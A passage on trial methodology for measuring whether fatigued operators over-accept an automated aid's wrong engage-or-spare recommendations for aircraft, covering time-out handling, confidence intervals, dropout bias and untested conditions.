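| Rested, 60 s | 24 | 95 | 1 | 1,015 | 62 | 3 |
| Rested, 18 s | 36 | 72 | 12 | 950 | 76 | 54 |
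| Tired, 60 s | 22 | 95 | 3 | 990 | 80 | 10 |
| Tired, 18 s | 42 | 54 | 24 | 886 | 86 | 108 |

With the short deadline, the measured effect of fatigue on overreliance depends on how time-outs are treated. If a time-out means that nothing happens, acceptance of wrong advice rises from 30% to 35% with fatigue. If the testers discard time-outs, it rises from 33% to 44%. If the system acts on its own recommendation unless somebody objects, it rises from 40% to 55%. Time-outs need their own columns because the same data can give an increase of five to 15 points.

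The trial report should count the aid's wrong recommendations to engage friends separately from its wrong recommendations to spare enemies, and give the unaided operators' errors on the same aircraft. Each estimate needs a confidence interval that accounts for repeated decisions by the same person or crew. If the testers publish anonymous results for each operator, a later programme with 20 operators of its own can properly pool the two sets of results.

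"Fatigued operators" is too vague a description of who took part. Readers need to know how long the operators had been awake, how much their sleepiness and reaction times changed, how much these varied, and how many people dropped out during the night. Dropouts matter because the operators who leave may be the ones coping worst, which would make the remaining group look more resistant to fatigue than the force is.

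Finally, the report should list the conditions the trial did not test, such as a second night awake, thirty aircraft on the screen, enemy jamming of the aid's sensors, and fear of dying. DOT&E cautions that a good experimental design provides no "magical" way to predict performance in conditions that nobody tested. A defensible conclusion from the table might be that 20 qualified operators in a simulator, after 26 hours awake and with 18 seconds per aircraft, accepted 35% of the aid's wrong recommendations and ran out of time on another 20%. The trial would not have shown the simpler claim that fatigue makes operators trust the machine.
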